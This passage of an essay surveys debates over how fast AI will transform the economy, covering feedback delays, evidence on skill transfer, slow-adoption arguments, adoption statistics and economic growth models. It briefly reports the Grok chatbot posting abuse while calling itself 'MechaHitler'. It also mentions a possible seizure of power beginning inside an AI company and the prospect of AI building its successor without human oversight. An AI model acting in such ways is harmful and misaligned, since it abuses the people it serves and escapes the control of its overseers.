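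The report can still affect a forecast of TED-AI by making an early SAR seem more likely. Suppose a skeptic thought a SAR had a 10% chance of arriving in 2027 and, if it did, a 20% chance of leading quickly to TED-AI, for 2% overall. If METR's evidence raises the first figure to 60% and leaves the second unchanged, the total rises to 12%. Someone who accepted the same 60% but put the second figure at 80% would arrive at 48%. Most of the remaining disagreement between them is about how quickly a SAR would lead to TED-AI, which METR didn't study.

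### Practice needs a source of problems

Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that nobody gets good at solving problems without a supply of them to practice on. A data center has that supply for coding, because code is text, the internet contains an enormous amount of it, and a computer can test it. For most other work, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of the steps people took. Reed compares learning from such material to training AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself, on chess commentary instead of games. He adds that Claude can write persuasively about the board game Dominion but isn't great at choosing winning strategies.

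Reed also points to how companies now improve their models. Mechanize, which sells training environments for reinforcement learning, says an engineer spends a week building each one to fix a single failure in a leading model. Reed thinks nobody would have to fix failures one at a time if skill at coding transferred easily to everything else. This is some evidence for his view, but companies might work this way even if skills transferred well, because it's cheaper to teach a common skill once than to have every copy of a model learn it on the job.

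An isolated AI could try to invent its own practice problems, but it would need a way to tell whether it was really improving. The title of Reed's essay refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that the automatic grader accepts on SWE-bench, a test in which models fix problems in real software projects. The scores are therefore inflated, though still informative. The inflation would probably be worse for a simulated election or product launch, because there is no check on those as good as a software test.

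Reed's more speculative objection comes from Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that markets bring together knowledge that no central planner has. On this view, there is no fact about what people will pay for a new product until they choose whether to buy it, so even a perfect simulator couldn't look it up beforehand.

Reed still expects superintelligence to come, but through the slow and expensive deployment of AI in the economy, or through AI companies building parts of an economy for themselves. He says his account of what data the companies lack is partly a guess. His claim that the relevant data don't exist at all for most tasks also seems too strong, since he thinks organizations with records of real economic activity have far more power than they realize. Those records must have some value for training, and a developer that bought them wouldn't have to carry out the recorded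 activity itself.

### Minutes and years

A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on an AI chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. To judge a new kernel, a computer runs it, compares its output with that of a version known to be correct, and measures how long it took. A drug developer has to find out whether patients get better, and a company with a new strategy has to wait for customers and competitors to react. The times in this table are illustrative assumptions:

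| Task | Time from attempt to result | Rounds of feedback in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a kernel | 10 minutes | 52,560 |
| Changing a business strategy | 2 years | 0.5 |
| Developing a drug | 8 years | 0.125 |

Extra copies of an AI don't remove this difference. A thousand agents could try more than 52 million kernels in a year, and each could build on what the others had just found. With enough money and patients, they could also run a thousand drug programs at once. But every program would start from what people know today, and none would have final results for eight years. A second round based on those results would end in year 16.

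The contrast is less stark in practice, because a drug developer gets earlier signals from cells, animals and blood tests, and a business sees its sales every week. These signals let people abandon bad ideas sooner, but they can also mislead. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s, researchers found that drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats increased deaths. An AI that optimized for suppressing irregular heartbeats would have favored those drugs despite the harm to patients.

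Some forecasts of rapid progress fit only the top row of the table. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, predicts that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to make large numbers of AI chips work together. He thinks this will make experiments much easier but won't make the models "dramatically different in nature."

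### Substitutes for experience

People are the best counterexample to a strict version of Reed's argument. Humans didn't evolve to write software, and a new chief executive has usually never run that company before. People apply skills they learned elsewhere and learn the rest from fairly few examples. If automated researchers found a learning method this good, their AI could be deployed with no knowledge of most jobs and still master them quickly.

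Reed doubts that they could find such a method without a varied set of real problems to test it on. But the test problems don't have to include the jobs the AI will do. Patel suggests using unfamiliar video games and testing whether an AI that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. Tests like these could reward a general ability to learn. However, a method that does well on games with quick, clear results might do badly in an office where nobody explains what went wrong.

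How soon such a method will exist is uncertain. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training, was easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026. A year after Amodei's remark, *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, published on Patel's website, still argued that AI needs continual learning to do whole jobs as competently as people.

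A better learner would learn more from each result. Reed answers, correctly, that even a huge improvement in learning is useless without relevant data, but an AI will seldom face a job about which it knows nothing relevant. The wait for results is harder to overcome, since an AI that can learn from one drug trial what a person learns from ten still has to wait for that trial.

Old records can sometimes replace the wait. Google DeepMind's GraphCast learned to forecast the weather from about four decades of archived observations. Hospitals, courts and companies have archives too, but these are less complete as a source of practice because they cover only what people chose to do. A hospital's files record how a patient fared on the drug she took, so a model has to infer how she would have fared on another, and there is no direct record for a drug that nobody has made.

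Deployment could also make AI improve faster. Patel has described a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which copies of an AI learn while doing many different jobs and combine what they have learned. A million copies working for a year would gain a million years of experience, as much as 25,000 people get in 40-year careers. Patel thought in 2025 that such a system might in effect become superintelligent quite rapidly, without further improvement in its algorithms. In the AI Futures Project's account of its model, Kokotajlo similarly suggests that learning from all deployed agents might make up for their inefficient use of data.

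This reply accepts much of what Reed says, and Reed cites Patel's idea as a version of his own view. If they are right, the explosion can't take place entirely inside a data center, and its start depends partly on how quickly employers adopt AI. After that it could be fast in jobs such as handling complaints, where the same problem comes up thousands of times a day and the result is known within a week. It would help much less with winning US presidential elections, which happen only once every four years.

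### Evidence of transfer

The fast view is right only if skills learned on tasks a computer can grade carry over to tasks it can't. Patel notes that developers first built reasoning models to solve high school mathematics and simple coding problems, and that these models are now useful in many fields. He expects equally broad gains if automated research compresses the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into a single year. But past progress took place while companies were hiring experts to produce training data and learning from how people used their products. A year of isolated research would provide less expert data and less feedback from users.

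Huan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested transfer more directly by training the same model on mathematics alone in different ways. The gains from reinforcement learning carried over well to other fields, while training the model to imitate worked solutions often made it lose abilities it already had. They also examined about 20 published reasoning models, most of which had improved at mathematics without comparable gains elsewhere. The experiment is good evidence that the training method matters, but weaker evidence about work that is hard to grade, because many of the tests in other fields also had answers that a computer could check.

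The UK's AI Security Institute has found that AI models have expert-level skill well beyond mathematics and code. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment failed. These tasks are much closer to real science than a multiple-choice exam. But developers may have trained their models on biology directly, so the results can't establish that the skill carried over from other training. Advising on a failed experiment is also easier to practice than choosing a drug that will prove to work eight years later.

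Reed complains that when Patel repeatedly asked Amodei for evidence that reinforcement learning generalizes, Amodei kept comparing it to early language models such as GPT-2, which generalized after training on a broad range of text. The comparison is reasonable, but Amodei is using it to predict what broader training will do. Naam reads internal data from OpenAI and Google as showing that success on mechanically graded tasks carries over poorly even to the messier parts of AI research. If he's right, poor transfer is already an obstacle to building a superhuman AI researcher.

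The evidence suggests that some of what models learn on one task carries over to others, more than if they learned each task separately, but it doesn't yet support the assumption that a system good enough to replace AI researchers would be only months from replacing everyone else who works remotely.

### When experiments and materials are the limit

Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's essay on self-improvement, is agnostic about a sudden takeoff but expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most or all respects soon either way. He has also asked how much difference more intelligence would make if people are already short of something else, such as data, experiments or materials.

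Intelligence can greatly reduce the number of experiments needed, but only up to a point. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely explanations for a disease. Testing them one at a time would take about 500 experiments on average. A better scientist might design each yes-or-no experiment to eliminate half of the remaining explanations, and finish in about ten, since $2^{10}$ is 1,024. Even a far more intelligent scientist couldn't get the average much below ten without already having information that makes some explanations more likely than others. Good use of old records would provide some of that information.

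Narayanan and Kapoor think that chance limits how well anyone can predict events such as elections, and that trained human forecasters are already close to that limit. If they are right, an AI couldn't do much better than people at some of the work that TED-AI has to do. That wouldn't stop it from qualifying, because in forecasting it would only have to match the best people.

Materials are a different kind of limit. News India Times' *The AI Folks Don't Seem to Understand Intelligence* gives the example of the Manhattan Project, which gathered many of the world's best physicists at Los Alamos. The laboratory accounted for only 4% of the project's cost of almost $2 billion, while 80% went to the plants that made uranium and plutonium. Better scientists might have saved time by designing quicker plants, and the cost shares don't show how much, but someone would still have had to build the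 plants.

The same column says that intelligence might improve the success rate of cancer research, which alone could be worth a great deal. If one drug program in ten succeeds today and an AI raises that to five in ten, the same number of trials will produce five times as many drugs, but each drug will still take as long to develop.

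## Why skeptics expect slow adoption

Even an AI that could do every job would change the economy only as fast as employers, hospitals and governments adopted it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect adoption to take decades. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027*. The essay is partly a prediction and partly advice, since they think people can and should stay in control of AI as they do of other tools. The prediction is their median outcome, and they attach no probabilities to it.

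Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for slow adoption doesn't require AI to stop improving. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change whether people agree with them. They told the *AI 2027* forecasters that the world in 2027 would look much like it did in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider themselves AI skeptics, and they expect AI to affect work more than most economists do.

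### Four stages, each with its own pace

Narayanan and Kapoor adapt a standard theory of how innovations spread. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns the methods into products, adoption is people starting to use the products, and adaptation is the slower change in organizations, laws and habits that makes the products really useful. In a World Bank talk that shares the essay's title, Narayanan gives each stage an example, a way to measure it and a list of what slows it down:

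| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps its users | Capable models are not yet reliable products |
| Adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Economic indicators | Organizations, laws and norms |

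Invention is limited because more research doesn't always bring more new ideas. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and since then most have worked on one design, the transformer. Narayanan and Kapoor point to an analysis of over a billion citations, in which new ideas gained recognition less easily in fields that published more papers. If that applies to AI, large amounts of machine-written research could make the problem worse.

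Innovation is slow because a model can be capable of a task without being reliable at it. A model that handles 95% of refund requests correctly would do well on a benchmark, but at a shop with 10,000 requests a week it would get 500 wrong. Tests can also measure the wrong thing. Narayanan points out that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions.

Adoption takes time because people have to find out what a product is good for. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow adoption, but they also report that use of these models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. At least some of the obstacle was that users had to choose the model from a menu, and a better product removed that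 obstacle almost at once.

Adaptation often requires many people to change together. The guide's example is American air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the harm from the delay. Law can also slow adoption in ways that better models would not fix. In Mowshowitz's *AI #193* (2026), the head of the logistics company Flexport describes asking a large European competitor how it was using AI. The competitor said it couldn't use AI because of German works councils, which represent employees within a company.

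Slow adoption also slows innovation, because developers learn from how people use a product. Self-driving cars took more than two decades partly because developers could put more cars on the road only after the previous ones had proved safe. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) objects that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay must come from how inefficiently the cars learned. This is a good objection about learning, but it is weaker on regulatory approval, because even if a car learned to drive in an afternoon, its developer would still have to convince a regulator that it was safe.

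### The electric factory

Narayanan compares adaptation to the electrification of factories. In a factory of the 1880s, one large steam engine turned shafts that ran the length of the building, and belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. The machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them, which often meant stacking them on several floors. Factories that electrified early usually replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept everything else, which was quick but saved little.

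The large gains from electricity came when factory owners gave each machine its own small motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, on one floor, and stop one without stopping the rest. But this required new buildings, different jobs for the workers, and managers who understood the new system. The economic historian Paul David found that American productivity didn't surge until the 1920s, about 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station.

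AI has a big advantage over electricity because nobody has to wire buildings for it. A new model reaches hundreds of millions of people on the day of its release. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and think it explains why AI feels so much faster than earlier technologies. People who got the internet in the 1990s usually waited years for computers to become affordable, and had some practice at work or at a friend's house before they bought one. With AI, people have to decide immediately whether to use each new feature, and they usually decide not to. The guide sums this up as "deployment is not diffusion", and estimates that instant deployment has made diffusion only slightly faster.

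The blogger oliviahelens (2026), in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, doubts that electricity is the right comparison, because earlier technologies gave people better tools for acting on their ideas, whereas AI does some of the thinking. She grants that Narayanan and Kapoor might be completely right about diffusion, and that they are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labor market will be unrecognizable by 2035. But she argues that slow institutions can delay a technology without making it resemble earlier ones. This is a reasonable objection to the word "normal", but it does little to weaken the forecast of slow economic change.

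### Rules for high-stakes work

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. With colleagues, they listed about 50 systems that used machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as by predicting who will commit a crime or which children are at risk of abuse. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old, and none used a transformer. An advantage of simple methods is that people can see how they reach a result and predict where they will go wrong.

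Complicated AI systems can fail in ways their developers didn't anticipate. The medical software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in real hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and gave doctors a large number of false alarms. Failures like this are one reason for rules such as the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices and the European Union's strict requirements for high-risk AI. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore predict that AI will continue to spread slowly in work like this.

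The AI Futures Project thinks skeptics are looking at an outdated kind of AI. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool had to buy it, connect it to its records and train its staff, while a doctor who wants a second opinion from ChatGPT only has to type in the treatment plan. The project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. One of its members, himself a doctor, finds that figure believable from what he sees among his colleagues.

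The guide cites a very different figure from an American Medical Association survey, in which about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. A majority used AI for something, but that included transcribing dictated notes. The two surveys asked different questions, so both numbers may be right. Even if the higher number is right, most of these doctors presumably still make the decisions themselves, and the law holds them responsible for the result. Informal use can spread very widely without giving AI any of the authority that the safety rules limit.

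### Capability and power

Skeptics also dispute what AI's intelligence would accomplish. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to modify its environment. People today are far more powerful than people 10,000 years ago, mainly because of better tools and institutions and hardly at all because of changes in their brains. On this view, AI is another tool that adds to human power as long as humans control it. A model that could manage a power station perfectly has no power over one until somebody gives it access, and that person can attach conditions.

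Some skeptics also doubt that AI will far surpass people at most tasks. Computers beat people at chess because the game rewards enormous amounts of calculation, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI can do much better than trained forecasters at predicting events. They also predict that it won't meaningfully outperform people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

Oliviahelens thinks this argument repeats a mistake from the history of chess. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted teams of one human and one computer, and maintained for years that they were better than the strongest computer alone. By about 2013 the human had become useless. If AI is always compared with a person using AI, every improvement in the AI counts as an improvement in the person until the person stops contributing. She also cites the Forecasting Research Institute's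 projection that language models will match the best human forecasters by the middle of 2027. Matching them wouldn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose prediction allows the humans to work in teams with simple software, but it would make their prediction harder to defend.

The distinction between capability and power is most useful as a warning against assuming that an AI will transform the world because it scores well on tests. It is less reassuring about whether people will keep control of AI. People give away access when doing so saves them money, and supervisors would be under pressure to give more of it to an AI that was better at the work than they were.

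### If AI improves itself

The original essay barely discussed self-improving AI, which surprised Scott Alexander, who considers it the main point in dispute. The guide explains that Narayanan and Kapoor gave it little space because they think the obstacles to deploying powerful AI lie outside the AI, in the need for experiments, customers, laws and trust, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. Of the four stages, self-improvement speeds up invention, but a drug still needs a trial and a court still needs to change its procedures. They wrote in 2025 that their argument applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up."

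In a footnote to the guide, they nevertheless concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved. By the summer of 2026, Narayanan had made this concession part of his main argument. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan 2026), a keynote at a leading machine learning conference, he said that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as his example. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. This position is more defensible than the one in the essay, but it gives up part of what made the essay distinctive, because whether such a discontinuity is coming is the question the fast forecasters want to argue about.

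In September 2026, Narayanan responded to Anthropic's graph of how much of the company's research Claude leads. He wrote that delegating tasks isn't the same as automating them, that automating tasks doesn't automate the whole process, and that even an automated process may not bring faster progress, let alone an intelligence explosion. He cites software engineering as a precedent. Many teams now have AI write nearly all of their code. They ship somewhat faster, but it is unclear whether their users are better off. A year earlier, people had expected this level of AI use to make output explode and engineers obsolete.

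Narayanan adds that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, and that AI could worsen the slowdown if everyone gets ideas from the same few models. He expects AI to take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task. Humans would keep the work between tasks, such as deciding what the tasks should be, and so would remain a bottleneck. He welcomes that because it gives people regular chances to check what the AI is doing. He thinks this arrangement could end if AI builds its successor without people, and that regulators should concentrate on that possibility.

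METR found in November that AI caused most of the recent speedup at Anthropic. If that is right, automating tasks has already sped up progress in at least one company with people still in charge, which is relevant to one step in Narayanan's argument. The finding doesn't contradict the rest of his argument, because METR measured progress mostly by benchmark scores, which belong to the first of the four stages in his table.

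### Whether the boldest adopters set the pace

The AI Futures Project's main reply is that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious institutions, but the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. Its example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. After an update in July 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company briefly took it down and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. This suggests that people don't wait decades for every small inaccuracy to be fixed before they use AI.

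The argument that the boldest adopters will set the pace is strongest where companies compete for customers. If one software company halves its costs with AI, its rivals have to follow or lose their customers, even if they would have preferred to wait. This pressure is much weaker where a bold newcomer can't take the customers. A hospital can't skip the approval of a device to get ahead of the hospital across town, and the local court has no competitors. So the boldest adopters will probably set the pace in software, advertising and finance, but a large part of the economy could still move only as fast as its regulators allow.

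The project's second reply depends less on the economy. In its scenario, the adopters that matter are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone and already use their newest models in their research. In 2025, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four of them. The project expects that if such companies reached superintelligence, it would help them overcome the remaining obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape.

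This seems right about where the danger would come from. Slow adoption by dentists would not prevent an accident or a seizure of power that began inside an AI company. But it means much of the debate about diffusion concerns only the last step in the fast view's argument, the transformed economy. The claim that superintelligence would remove the red tape also assumes that officials and voters can be persuaded quickly, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny.

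### A worker instead of a tool

Electric motors required new factories because they were so unlike steam engines. An AI that works like a person might not require much reorganization, since offices are already designed for people. It could have an email account, read the company's documents, join calls and report to a manager. The AI Futures Project compares using AI to a lawyer consulting a paralegal, and thinks AI has spread so widely, often against company policy, because it resembles humans.

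Probably the best argument that AI will spread faster than electricity did is that it would save employers more money. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor saved an owner some fuel, which was little reason to hurry, while replacing an employee with software saves most of a salary. Firms would see these savings before they reorganized, so every competitor would have a reason to act.

This argument applies only to an AI that can do the whole job. If it does nine tenths of the work, somebody has to find the other tenth, do it and check the rest, which takes the kind of reorganization that a complete replacement was supposed to avoid. Most of today's systems can do only part of a job. Even a complete replacement might produce less than expected at first. Using AI to draft a contract in a minute saves little time if the other side's lawyers take three weeks to answer, and according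 to the guide, the parts of a job that AI speeds up are often not the ones holding it back. In law and science, faster work can also escalate into a contest in which each side files more documents and nobody is better off.

### What the adoption figures measure

People can disagree strongly about whether AI is spreading fast, in large part because several sources give figures for how far it has spread that measure different things.

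| Figure | What it means | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT weekly | They open it at least once a week | How long they use it, and for what |
| 22% of US firms used AI in July 2026, up from about 18% in November 2025 | They answered yes to the same Census Bureau question | How much of their work involves AI |
| 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion are scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier | They are expanding their use of agents beyond trials | How much the agents do |
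| 37% of companies report any effect on operating profit, unchanged in a year | AI has changed profit by some amount | Whether the amount has grown |
| Revenue of the leading AI companies was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026 | Customers are paying much more in total | How much the customers gain |

The number of users is the most impressive measure of adoption and the least informative, because a student who asks one question counts as much as a programmer who runs agents all day. Narayanan and Kapoor object for the same reason to a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, which is too short a time for anyone to reorganize their work. They also noted that its growth then slowed sharply. The later rise to 1.2 billion users shows that ChatGPT appealed to many more people than curious early users.

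An older study found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI (language models and image generators) by August 2024. Generative AI spread faster than the personal computer, which 20% had adopted three years after it reached the mass market. But people used AI for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, and gives the example of Amazon, where the average person spends only a few minutes a week. It also expects the hours spent using AI to grow quickly.

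If the share of firms using AI kept rising at the pace in the Census figures, four percentage points every eight months, it would reach half in early 2031 and 80% in early 2036. New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first and then faster, and a simple curve of that kind fitted to the same two data points reaches half in late 2029 and 80% in the summer of 2033. Either way, adoption would take years longer than the development of AI itself does in the fast forecasts. But the survey counts a two-person bakery and a bank with 200,000 employees as one firm each, so AI could be doing a great deal of the economy's work before most firms use it. The survey may also miss employees who use AI without telling anyone. In one survey that the project cites, the share of legal professionals using AI went from 19% to 79% in a year.

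The two figures on large companies come from McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*. More of these companies are expanding their use of agents, but the share reporting an effect on profit hasn't grown. Skeptics can fairly treat this as evidence that using AI and benefiting from it are different stages. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the companies may still be paying for changes that will bring profits later, and because competition can make them pass the savings on to customers. The profit figure also counts companies reporting any effect at all, so a company whose gain rose from 1% to 10% would leave it unchanged.

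Revenue is the strongest evidence for fast adoption, since few customers keep paying for a product they don't use. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This looks like a clear acceleration. But OpenAI had been growing 3–4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold. If Anthropic has a fifth of the total and each company keeps to its own rate, taking 3.5 for OpenAI, the total grows

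$$0.8 \times 3.5 + 0.2 \times 10 = 4.8$$

times in a year. Once Anthropic has half, the total grows 6.75-fold. Most of the apparent acceleration could therefore occur without either company growing any faster than before. Todd makes this point himself, and asks whether Anthropic can keep up its rate now that it is so large.

### Why one side says fast and the other slow

Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a single source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion. That equals about 0.2% of the American economy, which skeptics see as tiny for a technology that is supposed to transform it. People who expect rapid change point instead to the growth rate, since two more years of tenfold annual growth would bring revenue to $6.5 trillion, or about a fifth of the economy. Both sides have the numbers right, but they disagree about how long the growth can last. Past data can't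 settle this, because although no company that large has ever kept growing so fast, none has sold anything quite like this either.

In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* (2026), the commentator Richard Hanania, who considers AI a normal technology, says that people like him trust market indicators, while the other side trusts people who work in the industry. This is only partly true, because the AI Futures Project also cites revenue and has started to forecast with it. The two sides often use the same indicator but interpret it differently.

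Much of that disagreement is about AI that doesn't exist yet. The adoption figures all describe responses to models that make mistakes, forget what they learn and need supervision. The project says its own figures are the lowest they will ever be. Today's adoption rate is a poor guide to the rate in 2029 if better AI removes the reasons for hesitating, but it may be a good one if those reasons are mostly laws, contracts and habits. Samuel Hammond, an economist quoted by Mowshowitz, puts adoption among the 500 largest American companies at only about half, with very low spending. Dean Ball of OpenAI says he still occasionally meets companies among the top 100 that don't use coding agents. Both conclude that diffusion is at a very early stage. Narayanan and Kapoor would consider that ordinary for a technology a few years old, while someone who expects the barriers to fall would see room for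 a lot of sudden growth.

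## Why automating many tasks may not automate all jobs

AI that could do most tasks might still leave most people in work, even if every employer adopted it the day it came out. A task is one piece of work, such as reading a scan, while a job is a bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. Forecasts of white-collar automation are also easy to confuse with forecasts of full automation. White-collar automation means that AI can do the work people now do at a computer, while full automation also includes the work of electricians, nurses and farm workers.

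In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more. The economist Charles Jones uses them as an example in his talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026). Radiologists do more than read scans, and when AI takes over some of their tasks, the rest can become more valuable. Jones thinks automating 75% of the tasks in a job can raise its pay. Uber drivers are in a worse position, because AI that can drive does essentially the whole job.

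Higher pay doesn't guarantee that as many people keep their jobs. Suppose a radiologist spends three quarters of her time reading scans, and AI starts reading them for free. She can now handle four times as many patients. If hospitals scan four times as many people, they need as many radiologists as before, but if they scan only twice as many, they need only half as many radiologists.

### Weak links

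*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) extends this reasoning to the whole economy. In its model, every product depends on many tasks, and plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another. Economists call the scarce tasks weak links. The idea goes back to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because a few rubber seals failed in the cold. The quality of the shuttle's other parts couldn't make up for the failed seals.

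How much the weak links matter depends on how easily one task can replace another (the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$). Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share $s$ of the economy, and nothing else changes. If $\sigma$ is below 1, total output is multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

The table applies this formula to different parts of the economy:

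| What AI does without limit | $\sigma$ = 0.2 | $\sigma$ = 0.3 | $\sigma$ = 0.5 | $\sigma$ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of the economy | 1.005 times | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| A third of the economy | 1.11 times | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half of the economy | 1.19 times | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% of the economy | 2.1 times | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

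In March 2026, Jones and Tonetti used an elasticity of 0.3 and put cognitive work at a third of the economy. Under those assumptions, infinite automation of that work would make the economy less than a fifth larger. Jones's article for the summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* counts cognitive labor as half of all inputs and gets a gain of 19%, according to *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the journal's managing editor. The formula gives that result for an elasticity of 0.2.

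These low values are plausible for past technology. As Jones points out, a desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power available in the early 1970s, but it has not made its owner 100 million times as productive. The table also shows that the results depend heavily on the elasticity, which nobody can measure for tasks AI has not yet automated. The elasticity may also rise over time, because a company that keeps running into the same bottleneck has a strong reason to redesign its product to need less of whatever is scarce.

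Jones and Tonetti also simulate AI taking over more tasks each year, including tasks in research. If automation continues as it has across American business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been without the acceleration. (Jones's slides from May 2026 give slightly larger effects.) In a second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the newer version. In the March version, incomes become infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some essential task. Jones therefore doubts that an economic explosion would come quickly but accepts that one could happen.

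The slow simulation depends on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which Jones and Tonetti used to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each period. They call this step "heroic". From the estimates, they infer that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The slow forecast would then need recalibrating, although the general argument about weak links would still hold.

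Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blogger's reply to Jones, accepts much of the model but predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The blogger expects robots to do general physical labor as well as a typical person by about 2030. After that, the weak links would be things like energy rather than the difficulty of replacing people. The reply identifies the main disagreement well. Jones's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. But the 2030 date rests largely on a big extrapolation to physical work from METR's time-horizon trend, which comes from tasks done on computers.

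### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low estimate of AI's economic effect is now mainly of historical interest. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, first circulated it in 2024 and published it in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He used Hulten's theorem, under which the overall gain from making a small part of the economy more efficient is roughly that part's share of the economy multiplied by the cost saving within it. *AI Economics* (2026) breaks the calculation into four factors.

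Acemoglu's first factor was the share of work, weighted by wages, that AI could affect, which he put at about 20%. He assumed that companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that work within ten years, which left 4.6% of the total. Experiments suggested that AI cut labor costs on such tasks by 27% on average, and labor made up about 53.5% of their cost. The gain in total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from given inputs, was therefore

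$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.27 \times 0.535 \approx 0.0066$$

or 0.66% over the whole ten years. Acemoglu treated this as a maximum. The experiments had mostly tested tasks that are easy to learn, and when he allowed for harder ones the gain fell to about 0.53%.

The arithmetic is sound, but two of the inputs could easily be much higher now. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, which was a rough stand-in for language models. The 27% came from systems that are now several years old. Keeping labor's share of the cost the same, larger inputs give these results:

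| Share of work affected | Labor cost saving | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 27% | 0.66% |
| 9.2% | 54% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 27% | 2.9% |
| 40% | 60% | 12.8% |

Doubling both inputs quadruples the gain. In the last row, annual growth rises by about 1.2 percentage points, which is large for an economy whose output per person usually grows about 2% a year. But the formula is less accurate for changes this big, because it ignores the weak links that would appear once AI had made some tasks very cheap.

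Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned Acemoglu's choice of data. Jones and Tonetti report that the pair estimated AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth, compared with Acemoglu's figure of less than 0.1. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes the more basic objection that he leaves out AI's effect on research. It says this effect could double productivity growth even if AI only makes research more reliant on computing power. Jones and Tonetti include research in their model and still get slow growth in the simulation based on past trends, so their argument is a better defense of a low forecast today than Acemoglu's 0.66% estimate.

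### Comparative advantage

Another argument for continued human work applies even if AI is better than people at everything. The nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at making every product. They gain when each concentrates on the products it can make by giving up the least of other products, which economists call its comparative advantage. The same reasoning applies to people and AI as long as there isn't enough AI to do everything.

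Take a town with 100 AI systems and 100 people, where the only work is drafting contracts and teaching lessons:

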